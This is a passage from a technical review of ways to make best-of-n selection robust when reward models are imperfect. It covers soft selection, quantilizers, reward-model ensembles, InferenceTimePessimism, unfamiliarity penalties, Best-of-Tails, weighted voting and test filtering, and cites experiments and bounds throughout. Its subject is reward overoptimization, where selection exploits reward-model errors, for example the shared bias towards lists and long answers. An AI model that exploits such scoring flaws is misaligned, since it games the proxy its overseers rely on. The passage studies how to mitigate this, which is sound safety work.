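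For Best-of-Poisson, the proportion in step 3 becomes u − 1 + u/(μu + 1), and the other steps stay the same. Soft best-of-n needs a simulation. The operator draws many pools of n candidates from the sample and computes the covariance between rank and true quality within each pool, weighting candidates by their chance of selection. As long as the average covariance is positive, raising λ improves the output. An implementer should follow the paper's appendix, since the formula in the main text doesn't restrict the covariance to candidates in the same pool.

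The marginal gain can be zero at a low point as well as at a peak. If quality falls at first and rises later, HedgeTune would return the worst possible setting. The theorem that there is a single turning point is stated too broadly for best-of-n and doesn't cover λ, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability when they tune λ. A simple safeguard is to compare true quality at the proposed setting with true quality at a single draw and at the largest n, and to accept the proposal only if it beats both.

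When the operator only caps the number of candidates, n, HedgeTune adds little, because the operator can read the best n off the audit's curve. It is more useful for setting λ and μ, which can take any value.

### Two experiments with soft selection

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on a fault they created. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers treated a reward model's scores as the summaries' true quality. They then made a corrupted score by reversing the order of the best 5, 10, 15 or 20% of summaries. They measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

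On this measure, best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both rose and then fell as n grew. When only the top 5% was corrupted, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than plain best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. Both methods used the same n, so lowering n for plain best-of-n would achieve some of that gain. The corruption was also mild, because even the summary that the corrupted score ranked first was better than about 95% of the pool, whereas a real reward model can rank a worthless answer first. The test used only one prompt, so it can't show how well a single λ would work across many.

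The other experiment used reward models whose errors came from training. Khalaf and colleagues used a large reward model, AlpacaRM, in place of a human judge. They trained small reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its choices. In half the conditions, they also added random errors to 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

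Quality declined more with noisy labels and with less training data. In runs where quality rose and then fell, soft selection with a tuned λ reached the same peak as best-of-n with a tuned n, and its quality then stayed nearly flat as the pool grew. In other runs, the reward model disagreed with the judge from the start, and the best setting was λ = 0 or a single candidate. In a few runs, quality fell or stayed level before rising at large n.

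These reward models were very weak by current standards. The smallest recent model that Gui and colleagues tested is more than twenty times as large. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can limit a downturn when one occurs, but gives little idea of how often a modern system needs them. It also shows no advantage for soft selection over a well-chosen cap, except that a tuned λ makes the choice of n less important. Gui and colleagues likewise report that their caps, which raised correctness on held-out test prompts, were competitive with a rank-based soft baseline.

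### Drawing at random from the top fraction

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit selection. A quantilizer ranks the base model's possible outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. For q = 10%, an operator can approximate this by generating 100 candidates and returning one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base model's, as long as each output's harm, which may be unknown, is never negative. Restricting the draw to a fraction q of outputs multiplies the probability of each remaining output by 1/q, so even if that fraction contains all the harmful outputs, expected harm rises by at most the same factor. No other rule with the same limit on how much it raises any output's probability achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer.

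The guarantee is only useful if the base model's ordinary outputs rarely do harm. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a quantilizer with q = 10% returns a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 requests. If one answer in 20 is dangerous, the limit is one in two. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that selection improves the answers, since the top-scoring tenth may be worse than the average answer.

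The other methods also limit how much selection can multiply an output's probability. The limit is n for Best-of-n, μ + 1 for Best-of-Poisson, and about λ for the ideal soft distribution when the scores are ranks. With each method's limit set to ten, the table gives the average quality of the returned answer for a perfect ranking and for one whose top 1% is worthless.

| Method | Setting | Perfect ranking | Top 1% worthless |
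|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Soft choice from a very large pool | λ = 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Random draw from the top fraction | q = 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The first three methods perform almost equally well. The quantilizer does better in both cases because it never returns answers from the lower 90% of the ranking. It needs a larger pool for this advantage, because with only ten candidates the top tenth is a single answer and the method is the same as best-of-10. With a pool of 100, its results are within 0.005 of the figures in the table. The advantage also depends on how much of the top of the ranking is faulty. If the whole top tenth were worthless, this quantilizer would always return a worthless answer, while best-of-10 would return an answer from below the top tenth about 35% of the time.

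### Different limits for different prompts

Some prompts yield a strong answer within a few draws and others need many, so a fixed n can waste computation, as *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) points out. Several methods let n vary. *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a total budget among a batch of prompts, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) weighs the higher score from more candidates against the time and computation needed to generate them.

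Methods that aim for a higher score don't necessarily reduce drift. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, for example, defines a reward model as one whose higher scores indicate preferable answers. If two prompts have scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and share 32 candidates, giving 8 to the first and 24 to the second raises the combined winning score by about 3% over an equal split. But if the wider spread comes from erratic scoring, the method gives extra candidates to the prompt where selection is less reliable.

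Another approach is to stop at the first answer whose score passes a threshold. If a fraction q of the base model's answers would pass, the first passing answer is a random draw from that top fraction. This rule is therefore a quantilizer, and it needs only 1/q draws on average. With q = 10%, it needs about ten candidates, the same number as best-of-10, to give the quality in the last row of the table.

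The threshold is hard to set because scores have no common zero across prompts, so a fixed threshold might admit half the answers to one prompt and none to another. The operator also needs a maximum number of draws, and drawing candidates one after another takes longer than drawing them in parallel. A verifier whose output means the same thing on every prompt avoids the first problem. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a threshold on such a learned score. On Countdown, a set of number puzzles, the threshold used about two draws on average and was more accurate than an adaptive majority vote at any budget. At equal budgets, it was also 6 to 13 percentage points more accurate than a rule that picks short reasoning. These results measure correctness, so they are good evidence that stopping early can save computation. They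 don't compare the threshold with a well-chosen cap when the reward model overrates some answers.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) vary how strongly the system favors high-scoring answers instead of how many candidates it draws. The strength depends on the highest scores for each prompt. If few answers score close to the maximum, the method selects almost as strictly as best-of-n, and if many do, it spreads the choice more evenly. They report better results than fixed-rule methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

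The method is attractive because it adapts to each prompt without labels. But like other signals based only on scores, it can't be used to distinguish a good top group from a bad one. Its tail estimate is also noisy, since the Hill estimator has a standard error of roughly a third of its value when it relies on ten top scores. Before using the method, an operator should check on labelled prompts that adapting to each prompt beats a fixed setting. Until that check succeeds, separate caps for each kind of task have better support, because the operator can choose and test them on labelled pools.

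### Choosing a method

The methods differ more in what they require than in the quality they deliver.

| Method | What the operator tunes | Labels | Candidates per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | n | A labelled pool | n |
| Soft best-of-n | λ, for a given n | A labelled pool | n, usually more than under a cap |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | A labelled pool | μ + 1 on average |
| Top fraction | q | A labelled pool, or an estimate of the base model's harm if only the guarantee matters | Several times 1/q |
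| Threshold | The threshold and a maximum n | Labels from many prompts, to check that the threshold carries over | About 1/q on average, one after another |

An operator who can choose n should start with a cap. In a large pool, soft selection on ranks with λ = 11 returns answers of the same average rank as best-of-10, with nearly the same distribution over ranks. Soft selection therefore requires generating many more candidates for about the same result. It makes more sense when n is fixed for another reason, for example because the system has already generated 64 programs to test them. Even then, the operator can apply a cap by scoring only ten randomly chosen candidates.

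Unlike the other methods, soft selection on the original scores, rather than on ranks, takes into account the size of the gaps between candidates. It can therefore pick a candidate almost every time when its score is far ahead, and choose nearly at random when several scores are about equal. This is useful if large gaps in score correspond to large differences in quality, which the operator can test on the labelled pool.

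Either way, the operator has to retune λ for each reward model and task, because no single degree of softness worked best in all of Khattar and colleagues' robot tests.

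## Discounting doubtful scores and adding other evidence

A cap on n or a softer choice does not distinguish doubtful high scores from reliable ones. An operator can do so with more evidence, such as disagreement among several reward models, an answer unlike the base model's usual output, other candidates that reach a different result, or a program that fails a test. Lowering a score when there is reason to think it may be too high is called pessimism.

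### Several reward models

Suppose three reward models score two answers. The first answer gets 9, 2 and 3, and the second gets 4, 4 and 5. Selecting by the mean picks the first answer, 4.67 against 4.33, because of the single 9. Selecting by the minimum picks the second, 4 against 2. The minimum works better if the 9 is a mistake, but the mean works better if the other two reward models missed something good about the first answer.

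A compromise is to multiply the variance among the scores by a chosen weight and subtract the result from their mean. The variance here is 9.56 for the first answer and 0.22 for the second, so the second ranks higher when the weight exceeds 0.036.

The minimum and the variance are meaningful only if the reward models share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Subtracting 8 from both of the first reward model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged, but the minimums become 1 and −4, so the first answer now wins. The mean still picks the same answer as before, because both answers' means fall by the same amount. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this with a training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. An operator using ready-made reward models can instead centre each model's scores by subtracting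 their average over the candidates for the prompt.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules with up to 12,500 candidates. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to assign the gold scores. With 12,500 candidates, selecting by the combined scores gave gold scores up to about 30% higher than selecting by a single reward model did on average. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, the advantage was about 75%. Gold scores did not decline as candidates were added under the minimum or the variance penalty, with or without the wrong labels. They did decline under the mean when labels were wrong, since a single inflated score still counts for a fifth of the total.

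Comparing the methods at 12,500 candidates favours the ensembles, because a single reward model whose results decline after a peak looks worst there. A well-chosen limit on the number of candidates would remove some of the difference. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether it matters how the reward models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. Some ensembles combined reward models trained from the same copy, and others combined reward models trained from different copies. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to an unselected one. The ensembles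 scored each summary by the mean of their members' scores.

| Parameters in each reward model | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

On dialogue, the three figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6% with 32 candidates and the largest reward models. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models on both tasks.

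The table also lets us compare an ensemble with a single model of similar total size. Five separately pretrained reward models of 770 million parameters each, 3.9 billion in total, score 85.0%, while one model of 3 billion scores 85.3%. On dialogue, the five models score slightly higher than the single large one, 79.2% to 77.9%. Five of the smallest models do much worse than one of the middle size. For an operator who can obtain a larger reward model, it is therefore worth trying before building an ensemble.

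### Why shared errors limit the gain

Averaging the scores of several reward models removes only the errors they don't share. In the Gaussian example, where quality and error have equal spreads, the highest-scoring of sixteen outputs has an expected quality of 1.25 with one reward model. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 1.61, close to the 1.77 of a perfect judge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models raises it only to 1.30, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.32.

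Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of an apparent gain remained when other reward models scored the same outputs. When they used a 3-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, the average score from that model rose by 2.21. The rise was 1.96 when measured with other reward models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 with those pretrained differently. All of the models had learned from the same human comparisons, so even 1.68 may overstate the real gain.

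Some errors appeared in every member of an ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants on the ensemble's scores, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline cases but understate it for outputs far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way. Selecting among 64 candidates changes outputs much less than this training did, but averaging the scores would still leave a shared preference for lists in place.

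Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion partly because their judge also supplied the training labels, so a bias shared by human labellers could not count as an error in their experiment.

Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one model with three output layers that achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. This result comes from training a language model on the scores, not from best-of-n. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to reduce compute, such as training a small set of additional weights for each member or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. A likely drawback for selection is that members built on one pretrained model tend to share its errors.

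### A limit on every selection rule

Ensembles improve the score itself. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the score is fixed, a better selection rule can help only up to a limit, which depends on two quantities for each prompt.

ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers, which requires scores and true quality to be on the same scale. The coverage coefficient C compares the base model with an ideal model that gives only good answers, and a large C means the base model covers those answers poorly. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the ideal model's answers. If the base model is correct 4% of the time and the ideal model gives the same correct answers and no others, each of them is 25 times as likely under the ideal model, so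 C is 25.

For C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a loss of true quality, compared with the ideal model, smaller than

¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 25 and ε² = 0.01, this is ¼ × √0.25, or 0.125. If quality runs from 0 to 1, every selection rule therefore loses at least an eighth of the scale in at least one case. It may lose much less in other cases with the same C and ε².

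The limit arises because errors can be concentrated in the answers that matter most. A reward model with a small average squared error, such as 0.01, could be perfect on 96% of answers and wrong by 0.5 on the other 4%, since 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01. If the user needs the answers in that 4%, the scores are a poor guide to them, and no one can tell this from the scores alone.

#### Why the guarantee for best-of-n gets worse

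Huang and colleagues also bound the loss from best-of-n. For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

C/n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it was under the base model. If the reward model overrates that output, its error can count up to n times as much in the average squared error.

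With C = 25 and ε² = 0.0001, the simplified bound is 0.35 at 100 candidates, 0.26 at about 290, 0.34 at 1,000 and 1.00 at 10,000. The theoretical limit, also without its constant, is 0.05. These figures illustrate how the guarantee changes with the number of candidates and don't predict the loss in a real system.

In some cases, best-of-n falls short of the limit. Even with the best n, its guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit shrinks in proportion to ε. If the typical error ε falls to an eighth, the guaranteed loss falls to a quarter and the limit falls to an eighth. When every answer is either right or wrong, however, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

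### InferenceTimePessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from Huang and colleagues, uses a setting β to control the strength of selection separately from the number of candidates. Smaller values of β favour high scores more strongly.

1. Draw n candidates and score them on a scale with a known maximum.
2. Find the cutoff t at which the average of max(0, score − t) over the candidates equals β.
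3. Go through a fresh batch of candidates one at a time. Reject any that score below t, and accept each of the others with probability (score − t)/(maximum − t).
4. Return the first candidate accepted. If the batch runs out, return one further random answer.

Suppose the scores in step 2 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the maximum is 1 and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 1/3. The algorithm never accepts an answer that scores 0.2, and it accepts answers that score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 70%.

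With this cutoff, no answer can become more than 3.3 times as likely as it was under the base model ((1 − 1/3)/0.2 ≈ 3.3). If one answer in a thousand is disastrous and has a perfect score, the system returns one about once in 300 requests. Best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time. Increasing n makes the cutoff more accurate but doesn't strengthen the selection.

The rule approximates the distribution that maximizes average score minus β times its chi-squared divergence from the base model. This divergence penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism matches the theoretical limit to within a constant factor. That β is about ε/√C, but an operator knows neither ε nor C. In the example with C = 25 and ε² = 0.0001, β would be 0.002, and the guarantee would require roughly 5,000 candidates even if the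 unknown constant in the formula were only 1.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, by resampling from 20,000 answers to each problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini. Each figure is uncertain by about one point.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
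| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

InferenceTimePessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Replacing OASST with ARMO-RM helped far more than changing the selection rule. The comparison used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n, so it doesn't show an advantage over best-of-n with a well-chosen cap on n. On harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions, many of the differences were too uncertain to show which method was better. Huang and colleagues suspect that marking answers only as right or wrong hides an advantage, because their theory also favours best-of-n in that case.

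### The reply based on win rate

Sriraman and Block argue that this theory makes best-of-n look worse than it is. (Adam Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues.) They judge selection by win rate instead of average quality, and they measure the reward model's error by e, the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not e or the answer best-of-n picks.

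With these measures, they prove that no rule can have a guarantee better than that of best-of-n with a well-chosen n by more than a logarithmic factor. A large n is still dangerous, because the part of the bound due to the reward model's errors grows at least in proportion to n × e.

They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than the variant they propose. InferenceTimePessimism's choices depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, while win rate depends only on the order. In the example with four candidates, squaring every score would leave the ranking unchanged but change the acceptance probabilities from 10%, 40% and 70% to about 5%, 27% and 59%.

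Their variant draws n candidates and returns one at random from the highest-scoring n/M. This is the same rule as a quantilizer with q = 1/M, reached by a different argument. Leaving out constants, its loss of win rate against an ideal model is at most

M × e + 1/n + the ideal model's excess over M

The last term is zero if the ideal model makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base model does. With M = 10, n = 100 and e = 1%, the other two terms add up to 0.11. Drawing more candidates lowers this bound slightly. For best-of-100, the error term alone is at least 100 × 1%, or 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The operator still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method unless a bound that improves with n is essential.

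The disagreement is about whether the size of a loss matters, since a rare disaster barely lowers a win rate. Win rate is a sensible measure for comparing two acceptable summaries, but average quality is safer for medical advice or robot control. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and most of the theoretical case against a well-tuned best-of-n no longer applies.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

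InferenceTimePessimism limits how much more likely any high-scoring answer can become, whether or not the answer is suspicious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead tries to identify suspicious answers individually. Its method, caution, lowers the score of an answer that looks unlike the base model's ordinary output.

A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a series of internal representations, which are lists of numbers, before it outputs a score. Yu and colleagues train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce one of these lists. The training data are ordinary answers from the base model, without labels. The predictor should come close on familiar kinds of answer and miss by more on unusual ones. The system then ranks candidates by

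score − weight × squared distance between the predicted and actual lists

The name reverses that of curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning system for reaching situations it can't yet predict.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems and tested it on three tasks. They used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at 512 candidates.

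| Task | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall at large n, though some decline remained in every case. More surprisingly, ranking by familiarity alone (the middle column) beat the reward model on all three tasks, and on two of them adding the quality score back made the results worse. This suggests that OASST's scores were a poor measure of these answers' quality. The results also leave open how much the penalty would help a more accurate reward model.

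In a separate test on GSM8K, the best mixture gave the penalty 80% of the weight and reached 81.0% accuracy at 512 candidates. With the same weight, a version that predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal representation reached 74.9%. This suggests that the reward model's representation contains useful information even when its score doesn't.

Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer again, and the two can run in parallel. The operator also has to train the predictor and use labelled answers to choose the weight. The main weakness is that a familiar answer can be wrong. In Wahi's second example, the worthless output that the base model produced half the time had the highest score. Caution would probably make that case worse. It would also penalize an excellent solution that the base model rarely finds.

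### Choosing the degree of pessimism for each prompt

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, sets the strength of selection separately for each prompt. It needs no additional model, because it works from the scores of the candidates. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the K highest scores, where K is about √n, and the next score below them.
2. For each of the K scores, calculate log((1 − next score)/(1 − score)). The average of these values is κ.
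3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a setting chosen in advance.
4. Pick a candidate at random, giving a score s the weight (1 + (α − 1)s/τ)^(1/(α − 1)), where τ is a temperature.

As α approaches 1, the weights become the exponential weights of soft best-of-n. At α = 2, they increase linearly with the score, which spreads the choice more evenly across the candidate outputs.

Suppose the five highest of sixteen scores for a prompt are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. These cluster near the maximum possible score, so κ is 1.45, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.94. For another prompt, the top five scores are 0.60, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55, which gives a κ of 0.06 and an α of 1.39. With τ = 0.1, the top answer to the first prompt is 1.11 times as likely to be chosen as an answer scoring 0.1 less. For the second prompt, this ratio is 1.38. With soft best-of-n, it would be 2.72 for both prompts.

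Hsu and colleagues tested the method with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. In their plots, best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lose quality, a pessimistic rule levels off early, and Best-of-Tails reaches a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and doesn't fall afterwards. However, the pessimistic rule they write down is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. Its weights are proportional to the score, with no adjustable cutoff, so an answer scoring 1 is never more than twice as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5. InferenceTimePessimism can select much more strictly when β is small, so the simplification may explain some of the early levelling off.

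Calculating κ adds negligible computation, but κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and scores that fall into several clusters can distort it. Like other signals based on scores alone, it doesn't measure whether the top answers are good.

### Agreement among the candidates

The other candidates can provide evidence about the top-scoring one. In 2024, Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularized best-of-n, which adds a term to each score that rewards staying close to the base model's usual output. One way to measure closeness is a candidate's average similarity to the others. According to Hsu and colleagues, Jinnai's group showed that using this measure corresponds to penalizing the Wasserstein distance between distributions.

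In the wrist example, suppose most candidates give a healing time of six to eight weeks, and the best of these scores 5.2. Another candidate gives two weeks and scores 6.0. If these two answers have average similarities to the other candidates of 0.8 and 0.3, and the similarity term has a weight of 2, their totals are 6.8 and 6.6, so the six-to-eight-week answer is selected. The same term would put a lone correct answer at a disadvantage if most candidates shared a misconception.

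Closeness can also mean a high probability under the base model. The operator then adds a multiple of the answer's log probability to its score, which requires access to the base model's likelihoods. This penalizes length, because each additional token (a word or part of a word) lowers the probability. If each token lowers the log probability by 0.5 and the multiple is 0.01, an answer of 300 tokens loses one point more than an answer of 100. The penalty may offset a reward model's preference for long answers, or may favor answers that omit detail the user needs.

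Voting uses agreement more directly when answers end in something that can be compared exactly, such as a number. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all the candidates with the same result and returns the result with the highest total. Suppose three candidates end in 42 with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, three end in 40 with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one ends in 36 with 0.9. Best-of-n returns 36, and a plain vote is tied between 42 and 40. Score-weighted voting returns 42, because the totals are 1.7 for 42, 1.0 for 40 and 0.9 for 36.

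As n grows, the winner is the result with the highest product of frequency and average score. This protects well against rare, overrated results. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a wrong result that appears in one of a thousand candidates has a product of at most 0.001, while a correct result that appears in 10% of candidates with an average score of 0.5 has 0.05. Voting doesn't protect against common mistakes. A wrong result that appears in 50% of candidates with an average score of 0.4 beats a correct one that appears in 20% with an average score of 0.8, and adding candidates makes that outcome more certain.

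Weighted voting also depends on the scale of the scores. Adding a large constant to every score does not change which answer best-of-n selects, but it makes a weighted vote close to a plain majority vote. Even with a suitable scale, voting can make poor use of a good reward model. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, selection by a learned scoring model kept improving after majority voting had levelled off. Summaries and advice rarely match exactly, so voting on them would require another model to decide which answers agree.

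### Testing before scoring

Running a program shows what it does, not just how its code looks, so the system can test every candidate program and discard those that fail before the reward model scores the rest.

The difficulty is that some wrong programs pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that such programs put a ceiling on repeated sampling, however much computation is available. If p is the share of correct programs, all correct programs pass, and a wrong one passes with probability f, the share of passing programs that are correct is

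p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Drawing more candidates doesn't change this share. With f = 5%, the share is 95% on a problem where half the programs are correct, but only 17% where 1% are correct.

On the harder problem, drawing more candidates can make the system less trustworthy. A single draw passes the tests about 6% of the time, so the system would usually report that it had found no solution. With 50 draws, at least one program passes 95% of the time, and a randomly chosen passing program is wrong 83% of the time. The extra draws raise the chance of returning a correct program from 1% to 16%, but they also raise the chance of returning a wrong one from 5% to 79%. If a wrong program is worse for the user than no program, the operator should limit the number of draws or leave the problem unsolved.

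The ceiling applies to a check with a fixed pass mark. Best-of-n with a graded score effectively raises the pass mark as n grows. In a later analysis by Yano and colleagues, accuracy can keep rising if correct answers increasingly dominate the highest scores. Zhao and colleagues also found sustained gains when Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own candidates. Neither result shows that the ceiling disappears for an ordinary set of tests, but both are reasons to combine tests with a score, as Anthropic did in its coding procedure.

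Combining tests with a reward model works only if the reward model can rank the programs that pass. Tests remove the obvious failures, so the wrong programs that remain may be the polished ones that a reward model overrates. An operator should measure rank accuracy only on passing programs, using a second set of tests not used for selection. If rank accuracy is below 50%, choosing at random among the passing programs is better than choosing the higher-scoring of two.

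### What each method needs

Only one of these methods needs likelihoods from the base model, but all of them need some labelled answers, at least to confirm that they improve on a cap.

| Method | Likelihoods | Additional models | What the labels are for | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reward models | No | Two or more reward models, preferably with different pretraining | Choosing how to combine the scores, and n | One more scoring pass per candidate for each added model |
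| InferenceTimePessimism | No | None | Choosing β | Often hundreds or thousands of candidates, and up to two batches |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | No | None | Choosing M | A pool several times as large as M |
| Caution | No | A predictor trained on unlabelled answers | Choosing the weight of the penalty | About one more scoring pass per candidate |
| Best-of-Tails | No | None | Choosing κ₀ and τ, and checking that they suit the task | Very little, but at least 50 candidates |
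| Regularized best-of-n, by similarity | No | A model that measures similarity | Choosing the weight of the term | Comparisons among all the candidates |
| Regularized best-of-n, by probability | Yes | None | Choosing the weight of the term | Very little if the base model reports likelihoods |
| Score-weighted voting | No | None, if results can be compared exactly | Checking the scale of the scores | Very little |
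| Tests before scoring | No | None, but suitable tests | Estimating how many wrong programs pass | Running every candidate |

If suitable tests exist, an operator should start with them, since they add evidence that the reward model lacks. For open-ended text, the best-supported addition is a larger reward model or a second one with different pretraining. The pessimistic rules are worth trying when the reward model can't be replaced and the system must draw a large pool of outputs. The operator should then use labelled prompts to compare these rules with best-of-n at the n where it performs best, not at the largest n available.
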